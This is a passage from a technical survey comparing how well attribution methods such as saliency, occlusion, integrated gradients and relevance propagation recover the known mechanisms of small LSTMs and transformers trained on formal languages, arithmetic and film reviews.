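The order of deletion makes this worse. If $N$ symbols have raised a counter, each gets a score of about $\tanh(Nv)/N$, so the symbols of the lowest counter score highest. The method therefore empties one counter before starting on the next, even if deleting other symbols would have made that unnecessary. In total, it deletes about half the string in some cases and three quarters in others. A mixture of these cases fits both the average of 64.3% and the wide spread.

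Gradient times input and occlusion fall in the same range for similar reasons. When a string has many a's, no single a has a measurable effect, so both methods mostly delete the symbols that complete pairs. Both also start with the counter that has the lowest count, because its tanh is steepest. The three averages differ by less than four points, a small difference for 100 strings with standard deviations of 12 to 14 points.

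Integrated gradients comes close to the best possible result because it gives credit to interchangeable symbols. Near the start of the integration path all symbols are weak, and it takes several a's to open the gate for a b. Each a shares the credit for every gate it helps open, so an earlier a scores at least as high as a later one. A b that follows many a's starts to count earlier on the path than one that follows few, so late b's score higher. Deleting early a's and late b's leaves early b's and late a's, which is one of the arrangements that the best solution uses.

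Saliency does worse than random deletion, which takes more than noise. Its score for a position includes the effect of adding symbols that aren't there. A symbol that is already present has pushed its own tanh unit onto a flatter part of the curve, so adding more of it has less effect. Positions that hold useful symbols therefore tend to score lower than later positions that hold useless ones. On acab, the weights give

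$$
\text{a: } 0, \qquad \text{c: } 0.49, \qquad \text{a: } 1.17, \qquad \text{b: } 1.00
$$

Deleting the b would end the test at once. Saliency deletes the second a first, which leaves the string True.

### Deletion as a yardstick

The subsequence task suits an ablation test unusually well because any string over the four symbols is a valid input. Deleting words from a sentence, by contrast, usually leaves something that isn't a sentence, which raises the same doubt as altering the pixels of an image.

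Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such inputs are for Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted an altered film-review sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned version, erasing the words an attribution method highlighted made 20% to 81% of sentences unnatural, depending on the method. Replacing those words with a mask symbol made more than 93% unnatural. For a version fine-tuned on the task, neither change made more than 2.3% unnatural.

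Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model rewrite the highlighted words so that the sentence stays fluent. They mask 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, stopping if the rewritten sentence changes the classifier's answer. The ranking of attribution methods was consistent across three rewriting models but changed with cruder replacements. To change the fine-tuned classifier's answer on film-review sentences, they had to mask 33% to 37% of the words when occlusion chose them, and 44% to 46% when the choice was random. Integrated gradients did no better than random choice, but this may be because they approximated the integral with only five steps.

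An ablation test also favours methods that resemble it. Arras and colleagues ran one on an LSTM that classified film reviews, removing up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. They scaled the results so that random removal scored 0% and occlusion, measured by the change in the class's probability, scored 100%. They used occlusion as the upper reference because its scores come from nearly the same procedure as the test. Relevance propagation with the signal-take-all rule reached 97%, and gradient times input reached 66%. Setting the removed words' vectors to zero instead of deleting the words gave similar results, so this trained LSTM doesn't seem to treat a zero vector as a reset.

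Occlusion's advantage on the ablation test shrinks when the test removes many symbols, because occlusion measures the effect of removing only one. This is why integrated gradients beats occlusion by 14 points on Hao's counter network.

Hao's test deletes only the top-ranked symbol, so it doesn't check the signs of the scores. To check them, Arras and colleagues added a second run. They took sentences that the LSTM had misclassified and removed the words with the lowest scores for the correct class, to see whether the answers improved. On the same scale, relevance propagation reached only 49% in this run. Squared gradients, which are never negative, did worse than random removal. In the subsequence counter network, no symbol counts against True, so skipping this run loses little, but it would be needed for the counting network.

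The ablation test also doesn't check the sizes of the scores. On acb in the counter network, integrated gradients gives the a eleven times the score of the b, while occlusion gives them equal scores, yet both methods need just one deletion. Occlusion on the automaton network also needs just one deletion if ties go to the first symbol, even though it highlights the irrelevant c.

*AttributionLab* (2023) checked deletion tests directly against known answers on a synthetic image task. It ranked eight attribution methods by how well their heatmaps matched the pixels known to matter, then ranked them again with standard tests. The rank correlation with the first ranking was 0.47 for a deletion test and 0.02 for an insertion test, which adds pixels instead of removing them. Integrated gradients came first in both tests but seventh against the known pixels.

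## Repeating the test on trained LSTMs

Researchers need to find out which algorithm a trained LSTM has learned before they repeat Hao's test on it. Otherwise, a strange heatmap may only mean that they guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Finding out what an LSTM has learned

The easiest check is to test the LSTM on longer strings than it saw in training, because a rule that is only approximately right tends to fail on them. The counter trained by Weiss and colleagues, for example, failed beyond 256 a's. Arras and colleagues did this kind of check in their arithmetic experiment. They trained on sequences of 4 to 10 numbers, used lengths 11 and 12 to decide which LSTMs to keep, and tested on lengths 13 and 14.

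The next step is to compare the LSTM's units with the quantity that the suspected algorithm tracks. For a counter, one plots a unit's cell state against the true count and looks for a straight line that is the same for strings of every length. Weiss and colleagues have already plotted units that rise and fall with the count, and Merrill's analysis of saturated LSTMs gives a reason to expect such counters. In a string of a's followed by b's, the count equals the position throughout the a's, so a unit that measured position would look just like a counter there. Strings with a's and b's in mixed order distinguish the two.

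To test whether the output depends on the unit, which a plot cannot show, one can change the cell state partway through a string and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In the hand-built counting network, raising the cell state by 0.462 anywhere in aabb has the same effect as an extra a, so the answer changes from False to True. A trained LSTM may spread its count over several units, in which case one can copy the whole state from one string to another. If the LSTM only counts, its state after aab should be interchangeable with its state after babaa, because both strings have one more a than b.

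Such interventions can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. Hao's two subsequence networks both answer True for acba. The weights imply the following answers if one sets part of the state to zero just before the final a:

| Part set to zero | Subsequence counter network | Subsequence automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | True | True |
| Cell state | False | True |
| Hidden state | True | False |

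The answers differ because only the counter network keeps its record of the completed pair in the cell state. Applying the same two interventions to a trained LSTM would also suggest which attribution errors to expect. For example, if the LSTM responds like the automaton network, an attribution method might assign all the relevance to the last symbol.

### Why perfect accuracy leaves the mechanism open

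Jumelet and Zuidema rely on accuracy alone. They argue that a perfect classifier must have learned the grammar. This is reasonable if it means the network has learned which symbols depend on each other, but perfect accuracy doesn't establish how the network keeps track of those dependencies, as Hao's two subsequence networks show.

Training can also produce very different solutions to one task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained on a Dyck language, which consists of correctly nested brackets, with two types of bracket and at most four levels of nesting. Earlier work had found transformers that attended mostly to the last unclosed bracket, much like looking at the top of a stack. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether this was typical.

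They first proved which two-layer transformers can predict the next bracket optimally at every length, assuming that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A pair that has already closed is irrelevant to what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel in the second layer. Otherwise, repeatedly inserting the same closed pair would eventually outweigh the last open bracket, and the transformer could no longer predict which type to close. Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Even a transformer that attends equally to every position can generate the language at any length, although one can't learn anything about the brackets from that pattern.

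In experiments by Wen and colleagues, all the transformers chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training, but most did not have stack-like attention. The researchers trained 40 copies of each design from different random starting weights and compared the copies' attention patterns on one string. The average squared distance between two patterns was 2.20, or 2.27 without information about position, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Restricting the first layer to bracket type and depth reduced the distance to 0.24, so a constrained design can make the learned mechanism much more predictable.

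The transformers did considerably worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the correct parsing algorithm. Adding a training penalty that discouraged the transformer from changing its output when closed brackets appeared in front of a string improved accuracy on long strings.

These results concern transformers, and an LSTM has no attention pattern to inspect. As with transformers, though, high accuracy on short strings doesn't identify the mechanism an LSTM uses. Several mechanisms can reach 97% or even 100%, including some that fail on longer strings.

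Overall accuracy can also hide which part of an algorithm a network has failed to learn. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs and transformers on strings generated by a known automaton, then compared each network's next-symbol probabilities with the automaton's, state by state. One branch of the automaton generated strings of a's, and the other generated strings with an odd number of b's. As the training data included more strings of the second kind, the transformer's error in the odd-count state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's.

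Snæbjarnarson and colleagues controlled exactly how often the training strings passed through a given state. Comparing datasets in which a state happened to be common or rare gave misleading results because other properties, such as string length, also varied. For a set of randomly generated automata, these differences reversed the apparent trend. A controlled comparison shows where a network departs from the automaton, but finding out how the network stores the state still requires interventions.

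### Adding and subtracting two numbers

The closest equivalent of Hao's test on trained LSTMs is the arithmetic experiment by Arras and colleagues. They made the LSTMs as small as possible, with one unit and 17 trainable weights, and used tasks with an obvious correct answer. Each time step provides a vector with two entries. At two random positions the number is in the first entry, and at all other positions it is in the second:

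$$
\begin{pmatrix}
0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0\\
n_1 & 0 & n_3 & n_4 & 0 & n_6
\end{pmatrix}
$$

The LSTM has to output $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other. Arras and colleagues avoided using separate symbols to mark the two numbers because it is unclear how much credit a marker should get. The numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, and in the addition task they can also lie between −1 and −0.5. They trained 50 LSTMs on each task and computed scores for 2,500 test sequences per LSTM.

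A good method should give $n_a$ a score proportional to its value. It should do the same for $n_b$, with the sign reversed in subtraction, and give every other position nothing. The experiment also included contextual decomposition, which linearises the LSTM's activation functions to split the final hidden state into a part due to one word and a part due to everything else. These are the average correlations between scores and numbers, with the share of all relevance that went to the two numbers that count:

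| Method | Addition: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share | Subtraction: $n_a$, $n_b$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25.4% |
| Relevance propagation, signal-take-all | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.95% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | 0.01, 0.10 | 18.1% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15.0% |
| Relevance propagation, absolute | 0.07, 0.12 | 18.0% | 0.01, −0.23 | 15.1% |
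| Relevance propagation, half | 0.29, 0.51 | 54.1% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 99.9% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49.4% |

Spreading the relevance evenly over a sequence of 13 or 14 positions would put about 15% of it on any two positions. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute rules did no better than this, and occlusion did only somewhat better.

Addition is an easy test because its output is a sum of the first entries, and most sensible methods give the same attributions for a sum. The plain gradient is an exception because its value for the first entry is 1 at every position, even where that entry is 0, so it cannot distinguish the two numbers from the rest. Arras and colleagues left out the gradient's results because they were poor.

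Subtraction is harder because the LSTM has to track which number came first. Gradient times input still works because a tiny change to either number doesn't change their order, and the output remains a linear function of both. The signal-take-all rule also works, which suggests that these one-unit LSTMs carry the numbers as signals and not in their gates.

Arras and colleagues think occlusion probably fails because the LSTMs always saw two relevant numbers in training and become unreliable when one is missing. The task doesn't define a correct answer when only one number remains. Under occlusion, an LSTM that added the remaining number would give correlations of 0.45 for $n_a$ and −1 for $n_b$, while one that subtracted it would give 1 and −0.45. The measured averages, 0.99 and −0.69, are closer to the values for subtraction.

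But about three quarters of occlusion's relevance went to the irrelevant positions. Occluding one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place, so a missing number cannot be the whole explanation. Every vector in training had one entry with an absolute value of at least 0.5, so the LSTMs never received a zero vector at any position. They may have learned to use an irrelevant number as a signal to keep their memory unchanged. If so, the zero vector disrupts them much as it disrupts Hao's automaton and stack networks.

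Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make the linearisation in contextual decomposition inaccurate. They did not test integrated gradients, because two earlier comparisons had found it worse than contextual decomposition and relevance propagation.

The signal-take-all rule succeeded, but Arras and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that its results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They give no figures but suggest that larger LSTMs may also store the numbers in their gates, which get no relevance under this rule. This can also happen in the addition task if all the numbers are positive, probably because a gate's value is never negative and so suits positive numbers. In the moneybag experiment, a trained LSTM used a gate in a similar way. Arras and colleagues treat the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement, so a method that passes it may still fail on a more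 complex network.

### The baseline decides which pairs stand out

Jumelet and Zuidema tested larger LSTMs, with 20 units, on tasks closer to Hao's. They scored pairs of symbols, because a formal language's rules usually concern how symbols relate. Their simplest task is the identity rule, in which a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so those two symbols are the only pair that matters. They also used Dyck-2, which has the same round and square brackets as Hao's bracket task, and a palindrome language, in which each symbol in the first half determines one in the second.

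The LSTMs had to distinguish valid strings from copies with a small error, such as one wrong bracket, and reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings. For every symbol with a known partner, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked that partner's score among the scores for all positions. A result of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random scores give about 0.5.

Group ablation is the pairwise version of occlusion. It replaces two symbols at once and records how much the output changes. Integrated Hessians apply integrated gradients twice, to measure how much one symbol contributes to another symbol's contribution. Both need a baseline to stand in for the original symbols:

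| Baseline | Identity rule: group ablation, integrated Hessians | Dyck-2: group ablation, integrated Hessians | Palindromes: group ablation, integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.49, 0.81 | 0.684, 0.591 | 0.450, 0.505 |
| Fixed swap of symbols | not reported | 1.000, 0.837 | 0.980, 0.637 |
| Random valid strings | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.916, 0.723 | 1.000, 0.693 |
| Random corrupted strings | 0.53, 0.31 | 0.884, 0.665 | 0.943, 0.535 |

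On the identity rule, the simplest of the three tasks, group ablation did no better than chance with zeros as the baseline, but found the right pair every time with random valid strings. The LSTM and the method were the same, so anyone who tried only zeros would have rejected the method because of a poor baseline.

For Dyck-2, the fixed swap exchanges round and square brackets and keeps their direction. Replacing both brackets of a matching pair, as when `[()]` becomes `(())`, leaves the string valid. Replacing any other two brackets makes it invalid, because at least one of them no longer matches its partner. This baseline separates matching pairs from all others so well because it is based on the rule that the test is meant to recover. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that nobody knows what the equivalent would be for ordinary language.

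Their most promising general alternative was to draw the missing symbols from strings that agree with the remaining symbols. On Dyck-2, this gave 0.956 for group ablation and 0.989 for the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs. The same index scored 0.555 with zeros. For a small grammar, one can list all strings up to a certain length and sample from those that fit. For English, another language model would have to generate the replacements, so the scores would depend partly on that model.

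No baseline suited every method. Archipelago, which measures the effect of keeping a pair and replacing everything else, scored 0.24 on the identity rule when the baselines were valid strings and 1.00 when they were corrupted. Inserting a valid pair into an already valid string changes nothing, while an invalid string becomes valid only when the first two symbols are inserted together.

Methods without a baseline did not reliably avoid the problem. The Hessian, which measures how the gradient for one symbol changes as another symbol changes, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but 0.413 on Dyck-2.

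The experiment leaves out relevance propagation. The scores can confirm that a method finds the pairs the grammar requires, but they can't show whether it would also find the symbols that a particular stack-like or counting mechanism uses.

### Saliency that fades over time

In Hao's automaton network, gradients almost vanish for every symbol but the last. Ismail and colleagues found a similar bias in trained LSTMs. Their explanation starts from the chain rule, which multiplies the derivative by another factor for each step back in time. They simplify this factor to

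$$
\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot \big(1-\tanh^2(c_t)\big) \odot f_t
$$

The terms from the forget gate, the output gate and the tanh are each at most 1, so their product shrinks over many steps. Multiplying all three at every step overstates the fading, because the output gate and the tanh apply only when the network reads the cell state. Along the cell state, only the forget gate multiplies the derivative. Saliency therefore fades when the forget gates are below 1, and a trained LSTM may or may not have learned to keep them close to 1.

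To measure the effect, Ismail and colleagues generated random noise with 100 features and 100 time steps. They then added 1 to the values inside a box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so the box held all the information about the class. The overlap in the table compares the saliency map with the input, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Position of the box | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap for a modified LSTM |
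|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| Steps 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| Steps 70 to 100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The modified LSTM can access earlier inputs at each step, which gives gradients a short path to them. It reached 100% accuracy in all three cases.

The blank map for the early box may be correct, because the ordinary LSTM's accuracy of 53.4% is close to guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the box. The middle box is better evidence of a fault in saliency, because the LSTM solved that task and could only have done so by using the box. However, the overlap measure depends on the size of the scores as well as their position, so a faint map in the right place also gets almost 0. That may be why the late box scored only 0.019.

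An experiment on brain scans gives stronger evidence. Volunteers performed tasks in a scanner and then rested, and an LSTM classified the task from the whole recording. Ismail and colleagues trained models on the rest period alone and found that they did no better than chance, which confirmed that the rest period was useless for identifying the task. Yet more than 70% of the features in the LSTM's top tenth by saliency came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the features picked out by saliency in the modified LSTM lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so saliency applied to the ordinary LSTM had missed information that the model was using.

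Training the network differently can reduce the bias without changing the architecture. In *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) repeatedly replaced the features with the lowest gradients during training and penalised the network if its output changed. On new versions of the three box datasets, an LSTM with ordinary training again produced better saliency maps the later the box occurred. With the new training, the position of the box no longer affected their quality.

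The new training helped less on a benchmark of ten synthetic time-series datasets. With ordinary training, the precision of the LSTM's gradient maps was 0.113 below that of a random ranking, and with the new training it was 0.119 below. For integrated gradients, the gap narrowed from 0.083 to 0.024. The new training also produces a different network, so it cannot help explain an LSTM that is already in use.

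### Do the rankings carry over to language?

Arras and colleagues allow a direct comparison between arithmetic and language, because they also ran most of the same methods on an LSTM that classified film reviews. The last two columns below give the full results of the word-removal test described earlier, on the same scale from 0 to 100. "Supporting" words favour the correct class, and "opposing" words count against it:

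| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, signal-take-all | Passes | Passes | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, based on the logit | Passes | Fails | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | Passes | Fails | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | Passes | Passes | 66 | 31 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional | Fails | Fails | 15 | 11 |
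| Relevance propagation, absolute | Fails | Fails | −1 | −1 |
| Relevance propagation, half | Fails | Fails | −3 | 3 |

Subtraction predicts the ranking of the product rules on reviews well, but it predicts the other results poorly. Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail subtraction but do better on reviews than gradient times input, which passes. Addition predicts the review results better, probably because many reviews contain words that favour a class regardless of their order, just as numbers contribute to a sum regardless of theirs. Occlusion also has an advantage on reviews because the test itself removes words.

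Arras and colleagues averaged the scores over 213 phrases of the type "not good" that this LSTM classified as negative. The signal-take-all rule gave the negation an average score of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. The negation's effect must travel at least partly through signals, because the rule would have given "not" a score of zero if the LSTM had used it only to open or close a gate, like the a in acb.

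Jumelet and Zuidema made a similar comparison with RoBERTa, a transformer that they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They checked whether each word's strongest partner was the word it depends on grammatically:

| Method | Dyck-2, zeros | English, zeros | English, padding symbol | English, random words by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 |
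| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.577 | 0.516 | not reported |

With zeros, the Shapley index came last of the three on brackets and first on English. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros did comparatively well on English because the zero vector is more neutral among RoBERTa's word vectors than among those of the small LSTMs.

Formal tasks may still predict results on language. The two experiments differ in architecture, size and training as well as in language, and nobody knows whether RoBERTa relies on grammatical dependencies the way the test assumes. If it uses other relations between words, a faithful method would score badly. Jumelet and Zuidema leave both explanations open and call the transfer from small, controlled tasks to large models an unsolved problem.

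Subject–verb agreement is a useful intermediate case because the language is natural but the relevant word is usually clear. A network choosing between "encourages" and "encourage" after "the link provided by the editor above" should rely on "link" and ignore the nearer noun "editor". Poerner and colleagues checked whether attribution methods gave the subject the highest score when a network predicted the verb's number correctly. They also joined fragments of different documents and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a fragment whose topic matched the network's answer.

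They found relevance propagation and DeepLIFT the most consistent across the two tests. Their own method, LIMSSE, did best on the joined documents. It runs the network on random short extracts and fits a simple linear model to the results. Their relevance propagation used the signal-take-all rule, so its success on the agreement test suggests that these networks did not carry the subject's number through gates alone.

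Poerner and colleagues applied all five of the methods that Hao tested to trained LSTMs, but only on English text, for which the algorithm is unknown. On the formal tasks, Arras and colleagues did not test integrated gradients. Jumelet and Zuidema did not test relevance propagation, and they scored pairs of inputs. An LSTM trained on Hao's subsequence task would allow a closer comparison. The interventions on acba could show where it stores information about earlier inputs, and its heatmaps could then be compared with those of the hand-built network that stores this information in the same place.
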